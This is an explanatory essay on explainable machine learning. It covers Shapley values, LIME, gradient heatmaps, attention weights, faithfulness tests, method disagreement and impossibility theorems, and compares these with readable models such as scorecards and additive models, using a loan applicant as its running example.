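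*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that Shapley values often explain why an output differs from the model's average, although there may be no real case with that average output either. For example, if the bank's average estimated risk is 25%, no applicant in its table has that score.

When features tend to occur together, the scores also depend on how a method fills in unknown features. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal company whose hiring model accepts every man and rejects every woman, regardless of how well they can lift. In the company's data, all the good lifters are men. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee originally defined it fills in unknown features with values typical of people who share the known ones. For a man who lifts well, it gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, because learning that someone is a good lifter reveals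 that he is a man. KernelSHAP, a common variant, fills in unknown features without using such links, and gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting. The first pair of scores could badly mislead someone checking the model for discrimination.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the variety of options makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless in practice. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) instead treats each option as the right answer to a different question. Ignoring the links between features is better for explaining the model, while accounting for them can be better for explaining the system the data describe. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a user who sees a bar chart labelled "SHAP" and can't tell which question it answers.

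For Ana, the main sets of scores and their questions are:

| Method | Low income | Missed payment | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference has neither problem | 20 | 30 | How can we divide the 50 points between that applicant and Ana? |
| Shapley values, reference is Ana's sister | 0 | 40 | Why is Ana's risk higher than her sister's? |
| LIME, all four applicants equally | 20 | 30 | How much does each fact add on average across the table? |
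| LIME, Ana and her two nearest neighbours | 30 | 40 | How much would Ana's risk fall if only that fact changed? |

### Heatmaps for images and text

A small picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, far too many to compute exact Shapley values. Many methods for images use gradients instead. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradients to make saliency maps. One backward pass through the network, the kind of calculation used in training, gives the gradient for every pixel. The map is brightest where a slight change to a pixel would most affect the score for a given label. If the doctor's software highlights the shadow on a chest scan, slight changes to the shadow would move the tumour score more than slight changes elsewhere.

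A small change to an input may have no effect on the output even when a large one would. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would give the function's only input a score of zero.

Their remedy, called integrated gradients, starts from a baseline such as a black image and changes it into the real image in small, equal steps, recording the gradients at each one. Each pixel's score is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way. In the example, the input changes by 2 and the average gradient is one half, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. For a real image, the pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that image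 and its output for the baseline, and 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to get close to that total.

The baseline matters here for the same reason as Ana's reference case. A black pixel is identical to a black baseline, so its score is always zero. This would be a serious limitation when explaining a network that recognises a collapsed lung partly by the dark area of air around it on an X-ray.

Integrated gradients can also disagree with Shapley values computed from the same baseline. Suppose the output is always the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it stays smaller as both rise together. Shapley values give each input half the credit because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other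 seems somewhat subjective.

When applied to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the method gave scores that clustered on a few spots that looked like lesions, positive around the edges and negative inside. It also scored the words in questions for a network that sorts them by the type of answer they need. The words "how many" pointed to a number, as they should, but the network had also learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

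Occlusion is easier to understand because it covers part of the input and checks how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across pictures and mapped how the probability of the correct label changed. The network labelled one picture of a dog with a ball "Pomeranian", but when the square covered the dog's face, the most probable label became "tennis ball". A drop in probability is direct evidence that the covered area matters to the network, but pictures with grey squares are unusual, and the network may partly be reacting to the square itself.

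LIME's approach also works for text, with sentences as the inputs. A user might give a chatbot a long leaflet about her medicines and want to know which sentences its answer depended on. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that removes random sets of sentences, measures how probable the original answer remains each time, and fits a score to each sentence. The scores can show her where to look in the leaflet, like citations.

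### Attention weights

Many language networks calculate attention weights, which determine how much information the network takes from each word at a given step. For years, researchers displayed these weights as explanations. They seemed ideal because they were part of the real calculation and required no extra computation. If a network classified a film review as negative and put most of its weight on "waste", researchers would naturally conclude that "waste" was the reason.

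Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on such a review. They replaced the weights with a very different set that emphasised other words, including "was", and the output stayed at 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. Across a range of tasks, the weights in their main networks also agreed only weakly with how much the output changed when they removed words. Attention can mislead partly because a word can affect the output by other routes. Some networks also pass information from word to word, so the weight on one word may reflect information from its neighbours.

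A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the rest of the network, which computes them, so the replacement weights might be ones the trained network would never produce. The objection weakens the film review example, but it does not show that a word with a high weight caused the output.

Attention weights contain useful evidence once they are calibrated against experiments. Modern language models have many sets of these weights, called heads, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaging them can give very inaccurate scores. They got better results by using experiments that removed text to learn which heads to rely on. The weights then predicted the effect of removing text about as well as much slower methods that repeat the removals for every answer.

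### Similar cases and training data

An explanation can also consist of examples. The bank could show the loan officer past borrowers who resembled Ana. If the bank also shows whether they repaid, the officer gets some evidence about whether 60% is a reasonable estimate, which no attribution provides. But someone has to decide which borrowers count as similar, and a handful of them is a small sample.

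Other methods look for the training examples that most influenced an output by estimating how it would have differed without them. A simpler option is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds passages in a language model's training data that match its output word for word. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the model writes a short biography of Celine Dion, and the matches include phrases about her birth date and her victory in the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest. A match gives the user a text to check, but the model might have written the same words without that passage, and the passage could be wrong.

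The lack of a match is weak evidence that no source exists. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in longer pieces of code often kept OLMoTrace from identifying their source, because each new name interrupts the match.

### Which methods people use

SHAP and LIME are still among the most common methods. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers interviewed 15 experts who work with language software. Eight had used SHAP, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 17 papers that used SHAP and 7 that used Grad-CAM, a gradient method that produces coarse heatmaps from a network's later layers.

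Medical reviews from 2026 report similar preferences, with exceptions. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of the 22 studies that used explanation methods used SHAP. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, however, 45 studies ranked features by overall importance and only 9 used SHAP. Many medical models come with no explanation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanation methods in only 40 of 213 studies, most commonly Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME.

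These reviews count published research, which may differ from what hospitals and banks show their staff. Even in research, the explanations are often unsuitable for someone deciding about one patient. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found that most explanations ranked features across all patients. A doctor can't tell from such a ranking why the model gave a particular patient a high risk.

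### What the scores leave out

An attribution does not show whether the output is right. If Ana's missed payment was the bank's mistake, her scores are still 20 and 30, because the model received the same file. A sensible-looking attribution can also make a wrong output more convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why a network had labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar as an electric one. The explanation highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They wrote that this increases trust in the classifier, since it shows that the mistake was not unreasonable. That may be a reason to trust the classifier as a whole, but it is not a reason to accept this particular label.

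A feature that affects the model's output may also have no effect on the real-world outcome. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* discusses a model that predicts a severe form of gallbladder inflammation. SHAP identified low potassium or sodium in the blood as an important predictor, and 87.7% of patients with the severe form had it, compared with 48.1% of the others. But the illness or its treatment might have lowered these levels. If so, correcting them would not prevent the severe form. Similarly, a high score for Ana's income doesn't show that a pay rise would make her more likely to repay.

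A score also doesn't reliably show what would change the decision. When Ana is compared with her sister, her income scores 0, yet a higher income would cut her estimated risk to 30% and get her the loan. The Shapley score of 20 is also misleading if she reads it as the benefit of a higher income, which is 30 points. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) adds that SHAP gives little guidance on whether to raise or lower a feature with many possible values. If Ana asks what would have got her the loan, the officer should change the application and run the model again.

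## When an explanation is true of the model

The bank's letter gave changes of address as the reason for refusing Ana. The reason was clear and believable, but the model had no feature for it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse faithfulness to the model with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation, like the letter's, may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation beside it for the model's reasoning.

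### Why approval cannot measure faithfulness

Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility, though it is the easiest way to evaluate one. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether the explanation was true would not need it. For example, an officer with the four-row table could see at once that the letter to Ana was false, but she would not need the letter.

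Comparing explanations with experts' answers has the same problem. Suppose researchers score heatmaps of chest scans by how well they match the areas that radiologists labelled as tumours. If the software flagged one scan only because of a mark left by the scanner, a faithful heatmap would highlight that mark and score lower than a heatmap that wrongly highlighted the tumour.

An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the sensible-looking explanations more convincing, so they would accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Such a system would be useful, but only for warning users that an output may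 be wrong.

### Testing an explanation against the model

A common test deletes parts of the input in the order an explanation ranks them, most important first, and records how quickly the output falls. Researchers can also start from an empty input and insert the parts in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two results into one score and searches for the rankings that do best on it.

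However, a model usually can't run with an input missing, so something has to take its place. In a photograph this might be a blurred patch or random noise, and the replacement itself may affect the network's output, just as the grey squares used for occlusion may. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows, by experiment and by theory, that rankings of attribution methods on these tests are also highly sensitive to the choice of replacement.

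Deletion can also miss inputs that matter jointly. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has a recent bankruptcy or an unpaid tax bill, and one applicant has both. Deleting either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so neither would appear to matter in a test that deletes one fact at a time. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each input contributes independently of the others.

When the explanation is itself a small model, as LIME's is, researchers can measure its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match those of the black box on similar cases. Fidelity depends on which cases are compared. The officer's simplified explanation of Ana's score is exact for three of the four possible applicants and 20 points too low for the fourth. LIME's equal-weight fit is 5 points off for all four. Both have an average error of 5 points, but only the simplified explanation is right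 about how a higher income would affect Ana's score.

Two models can also give the same outputs for different reasons. The officer who predicted refusals by checking whether applicants rent would discover her mistake only by testing the model on applicants who don't fit the usual pattern, such as a homeowner with both problems.

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting a known cause. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from one group of five objects, which included the espresso, so the baboon was irrelevant. After training, the network labelled about 77% of new pairs correctly, and both kinds of heatmap tested highlighted the espresso and not the baboon. The husky and wolf experiment with LIME used the same approach, with snow as the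 planted cause.

Researchers know the right answer only because they designed the task, so a method that finds an espresso beside a baboon may still fail on a bank's model with sixty related features. The network may also have learned a clue its designers did not intend, and a faithful heatmap would then look like a failure.

These tests can disagree about the same explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that this need not be a measurement error. A bright region in a heatmap could mean that the model's calculation runs through that region, or that removing the region would lower the model's score. Until someone decides which of these the heatmap is supposed to show, the tests have no single fact to measure.

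### What happens when researchers scramble the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a much less demanding test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the learned numbers, or weights, in trained image classifiers with random ones, working from the output layer back to the input, and compared the new heatmap with the original at each stage.

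When researchers scrambled the network, maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed however much of the network they scrambled. The same was true of a method that combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled several parts of the network. But the correlation between the old and new scores, with their signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. Someone who only looked at the pictures could easily have missed this.

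In another check, researchers shuffled the labels of the training images before training. The networks memorised more than 95% of the meaningless labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

The researchers compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output. For the doctor with the chest scan, a crisp outline around the shadow is therefore weak evidence that the software used the shadow.

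Later work has weakened these results. Yona and Greenfeld noted that a picture of one digit on a blank background has nothing to highlight except the digit, so a trained network and a random one might reasonably produce similar maps. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which digits were incomplete. The guided backpropagation maps for this network differed clearly from those for a random one. They concluded that some of the original failures came from the choice of task, and that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

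Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise does extremely well on the check, because random patterns don't resemble each other. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass. Some similarity between the maps before and after scrambling is also correct. If the early layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, scrambling the later layers cannot make that surface affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it dark both times.

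When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the change in output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients or integrated gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the scrambling check. Both critiques are consistent with the principle that a map must depend on the model to explain it. Scrambling is still a common check, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses it alongside deletion and insertion. Failing it can raise doubts about a method, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

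### When methods disagree

A user who sees two different explanations of one output has to choose between them or ignore both. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared whether the methods picked out the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. They rarely minded differences in the size of the scores, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against the refusal.

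The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One neural network rated defendants' risk from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method scored highest. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.

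The strongest and weakest agreement between explanation methods both occurred on photographs. LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches of each picture, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is practically no agreement.

Some of these measures exaggerate the problem. A ranking ignores the size of the scores, so a tiny difference can swap two features with almost equal scores and count as a disagreement. But a change of sign, which reverses whether a feature counted for or against the applicant, is harder to dismiss when a loan officer is looking for a reason to refuse.

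Krishna and colleagues showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the defendant data to find out how people choose between them. When participants saw a disagreement involving SHAP, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. They chose the least popular method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, 7.0% of the time. The most common reason they gave was that one method was better in general, for example because it had a stronger theory or a more recent paper (33%). Almost as often, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better (32%). Others said LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for data in tables (23%).

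None of these reasons is evidence about the model being explained, and choosing by intuition selects the more plausible explanation. Only 14 participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two measured how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's figure of 86% for people with no principled answer is 12 of these 14 people.

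Defenders of attribution reply that many of these methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace disagreements to choices such as the reference case, what replaces a missing input and what counts as "nearby". They think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two methods is correct. Ana's case supports them, since 20 and 0 were both correct scores for her income, depending on the comparison. Krishna and colleagues' results also fit this view, because the gradient methods that measure similar things often agreed strongly.

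*GRANITE* (2026) uses this diagnosis to look for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. In Ana's bank, a low income adds 30 points for people who have missed a payment and 10 points for people who haven't. If the bank explains the two groups separately, it no longer has to divide the extra 20 points, which removes one major source of disagreement. Methods may still disagree when features tend to occur together.

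Another proposal, in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to change the model by making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of its training. This could reduce conflicting explanations for users, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a bank would still have to test them against the model.

### An impossibility theorem

The defenders' reply assumes that each method answers at least one question that users have. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024) that a popular group of methods can completely fail to show how the output would change if an input were slightly different, which users often want to know.

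The theorem covers methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for the comparison cases. Linearity means that when a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have got on its own.

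For a small example, take a model whose only input is income. An applicant earns $30,000, and the bank compares her with someone who earns $50,000. Here are three possible models, with straight lines between the incomes shown:

| Income | Risk in model A | Risk in model B | Risk in model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| $30,000 (the applicant) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| $35,000 | 55% | 65% | 55% |
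| $50,000 (the comparison) | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Score for income | 20 | 20 | 50 |

When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal the whole difference in risk between the two people. Income therefore scores 20 in both model A and model B, although a $5,000 raise would lower the applicant's risk in model A and increase it in model B. Income scores 20 in model A and 50 in model C, although the two models predict the same risk for everyone with an income near hers. If the comparison person also had a risk of 60%, the score would be 0, however steeply the risk changed around $30,000.

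The proof extends this trick to models with many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues fix how a model behaves near the applicant, then change its behavior elsewhere until the score reaches any value they like. Linearity lets them do this for one input at a time. The model must be flexible enough to be changed in this way, as most neural networks are, and some of the comparison cases must lie outside the region the user is asking about.

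They state the result in the language of medical tests. Suppose a loan officer uses only the scores to decide whether a higher income would raise or lower the risk. Her sensitivity is the chance that she correctly recognises a model in which it lowers the risk, and her specificity is the chance that she correctly recognises one in which it raises the risk. Both are worst cases over all the models that are possible. The theorem is then:

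sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who tosses a coin gets one half for each, which also adds up to 1. So without knowing more about the model, the officer has no guarantee of doing better than a guess.

A worst case might be very rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of simple curves with randomly chosen shapes, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they used SHAP and integrated gradients to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. The predictions were close to guessing in almost every experiment.

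Simpler methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is less relevant to a doctor, because it concerned single pixels and she would want to know about a whole region.

These findings matter because people do draw such conclusions from Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a trial's results for patient survival, but values close to zero do not, in general, imply this.

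### What the theorem leaves standing

A score of 20 still correctly describes the gap between the applicant and the person she is compared with. The theorem concerns a further conclusion about what would happen if her income changed. That conclusion is safe if the model is linear, because every extra dollar has the same effect.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients because they are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that gradients reliably detect whether very small changes matter. In model B, a gradient would correctly show that the applicant's risk rises with a slightly higher income, but not that her risk would fall to 40% if she earned $50,000.

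The surest method is to choose one question and run the model enough times to answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of asking whether a 5% change to ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray could move the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. That is feasible for the developers of many models. A loan officer can't do it herself, but her bank could build a tool that answers the few questions its staff ask most.

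Later research has extended the negative result. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers every model of a known type that would give the same output for a particular case, then removes those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this rules out some previously possible pattern of outputs on other cases. This is a low bar, since even a small clue about a few similar applicants would meet it.

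They proved that SHAP fails it for decision trees, models that sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, if the series can be any length. It fails even for models that add up a separate effect for each input, as long as those effects can jump up and down without limit. In such a model, SHAP correctly reports the effect of Ana's income relative to the average, but this gives no information about the effect of any other income. Explanations for any number of additional applicants do not help. Gradients also fail for models whose output can change direction arbitrarily fast.

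This counts only what a person can rule out with certainty. A trained model may be far smoother than the strangest model that fits the explanation, but Günther and colleagues leave arguments about what is probable to future work. They also accept that such explanations can help people explore data or find bugs, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm.

Their results also show that the same methods become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough. SHAP passes if the number of successive questions in a tree is limited. In the income example, suppose the bank guarantees that its model never changes the risk by more than 1 point per $1,000 of income. The risk must fall by 20 points between $30,000 and $50,000, so it has to fall steadily. Model B is then impossible, and the score of 20 does show that a raise would help. A looser guarantee of 2 points per $1,000 would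 not rule out model B.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proposes a different fix, which keeps linearity but drops completeness and builds the explanation of a complicated model from explanations of very simple pieces. This puts the method outside the theorem's conditions, but doesn't guarantee that it will answer a user's question well.

### Inputs that move together

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It also shows that scoring groups of inputs can work where scoring each input separately does not. For Ana, a separate score for the combination of a low income and a missed payment could report the extra 20 points without dividing them between the two.

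Correlated inputs also make explanations unstable when a bank retrains its model. If applicants' incomes and rents nearly always rise together, a model that depends mainly on income and one that depends mainly on rent could be equally accurate. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and rent first for the other, so an applicant could get a different reason after a routine update even if her score stayed the same.

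*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete (placing every input in order). The proof was checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. The paper's partial remedy is to average the scores over many models, which makes them more stable but gives up the order within the correlated group. The average is a sensible description of what the data support, but it may not describe the single model that refused the applicant.

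### How much error is acceptable

Jacovi and Goldberg think the search for perfectly faithful explanations is hopeless. An explanation that people can follow leaves things out, so critics will always be able to find a case where it departs from the model. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input, and decide when an explanation is good enough to use. As with the gas law, users would also need to know where the explanation stops working.

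The officer's simplified explanation of Ana's score would need only a one-sentence warning that it should not be used for applicants who differ from Ana in both facts. With sixty features, the bank could not check every possible applicant, but it could test the explanation on a sample and report the typical and largest errors. The sample would have to include the comparisons that officers actually make, because an explanation can have a small average error over all customers and still be usually wrong about people close to the bank's limit.

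Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that researchers can use to report the assumptions behind their attributions. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) also asks researchers to state which question each method answers, because no single statistic can answer every question. A loan officer needs a much shorter version that gives the comparison case, the question answered and the likely error. She also needs someone other than the model's owner to check it, because several studies cited by Günther and colleagues found that an owner can make post-hoc explanations look harmless.

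## Models simple enough to be read directly

Some interpretable models handle many more inputs than the bank's four-row table, and a user can still follow them without a post-hoc explanation.

### Scorecards, rule lists and curves

A scorecard adds up points and converts the total into a risk. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin includes one that estimates the chance that someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. An algorithm called RiskSLIM used data to choose its five scoring rules. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest for violating a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 on release. Anyone aged 40 or over loses a point.

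| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man who leaves prison at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, so his estimated risk is 73.1%. If a judge learns that one of those arrests was a clerical error, she can subtract a point herself and read the new risk, 50%. She can also see that the score doesn't include the seriousness of the crime, which she may want to consider.

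A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the reader stops at the first one that applies. Rudin's example, from an algorithm called CORELS, predicts arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
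4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that relies on more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one mistake. The list is easy to use and also easy to criticise, because anyone can see that it predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no prior offences.

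A generalised additive model has one curve for each input. To get a prediction, the reader finds the height of each curve at the person's value and adds the heights to a baseline:

total = baseline + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−total</sup>)

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that estimates the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die by adding a score for each feature to a baseline. A total of 0 means a risk of 50%, and each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. The curve for age reaches 0.35 at 86, and a temperature of 42°C adds about 1. An 86-year-old with that fever and average scores for everything else therefore has a total of about −0.85, or a risk of 30%.

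Separate curves can't represent effects that occur only when inputs combine. An additive model that matched the first three rows of the bank's table would put Ana's risk at 49% instead of 60%. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for a few pairs of inputs, and a reader can view each term as a small heatmap. In a model like theirs, a low income combined with a missed payment can have its own entry. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this kind.

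### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks that organisations should use models like these for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain black boxes. Her argument has four steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation that always matched the black box would itself be the model, and nobody would need the black box.
2. Any explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere, so a user can't trust it in a particular case.
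3. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, interpretable models are often just as accurate.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. A perfect and readable copy would make the original unnecessary, but the loan officer may not need a copy. The bank can establish that "with a higher income, Ana's risk would have been 30%" by running the model once more, however complicated the model is. That statement is exactly true of the model, even though it leaves out nearly everything about other applicants.

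The argument against trusting imperfect explanations is stronger. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one output in ten, and the user can't tell which. It can still be useful, since doctors also use tests that are sometimes wrong. But doctors usually know how often a test fails and can order another, whereas people who receive explanations rarely know the error rate.

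Even a copy that reproduces a model's outputs can use different information to reach them. Rudin's example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race was a factor in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. That would not settle whether COMPAS is fair, but a court trying to correct it would need to know which facts it used.

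### The price in accuracy

Recent evidence can test the claim about accuracy better than the others. Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

Some recent comparisons support her. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM scored 0.8430. Two boosted-tree models (which add up many small decision trees), a neural network and a newer model called TabICL scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and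 Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with larger datasets and more inputs, though their advantage had narrowed over time.

The least favourable evidence comes from *TabArena*, a benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built from 51 datasets, hand-picked from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, so a model with a 400-point lead should win on ten datasets out of eleven. At launch, the best EBM entry had 1,292 points and the leader 1,569. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives ratings from late 2026, in which the best EBM entry has 1,254 points and the leader 1,957. With that gap, the leader should win on about 98% of datasets.

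The leader is a tabular foundation model, a network trained on many tables, often artificial ones, that can make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes the processing in such models as opaque.

Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so the size of the errors matters too. On average, the best model for each dataset had an error 21% lower than the EBM's and 17% lower than that of LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree model. For yes-or-no predictions, the benchmark defines error as 1 minus the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, above a random negative one. If the best model has an AUC of 0.90, a 21% gap in error would put the EBM at about 0.87, a difference that would probably matter to a hospital. TabArena splits its data at random, so the test cases resemble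 the training cases, and its results don't show whether the gap would persist if a recession changed which borrowers default.

How much performance a bank gives up also depends on which readable model it chooses. *XNNTab* (2025) tested models on seven datasets. On one, logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.701 and the boosted trees of XGBoost scored 0.716. On another, the scores were 0.476 and 0.942. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. It found no stable ranking for sorting cases into two classes, such as loans to approve or refuse, so a bank would have to try several methods. Methods that search for very short models took much longer to train.

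It is still fair to say that readable models are often as accurate as complex ones, but that claim is weaker than it was when Rudin wrote. A bank can't assume that it holds for its own data.

Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule makes sense even if interpretable models are usually less accurate, because a hospital would learn how much accuracy it gains by giving up a model it can read. Someone must then judge whether the gain is worth it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends a complex model only when its gain is both significant and relevant.

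Both rules face practical obstacles. Building a good readable model takes expertise that many organisations lack, and Rudin admits that companies have little reason to develop a three-rule model that anyone could copy for free.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

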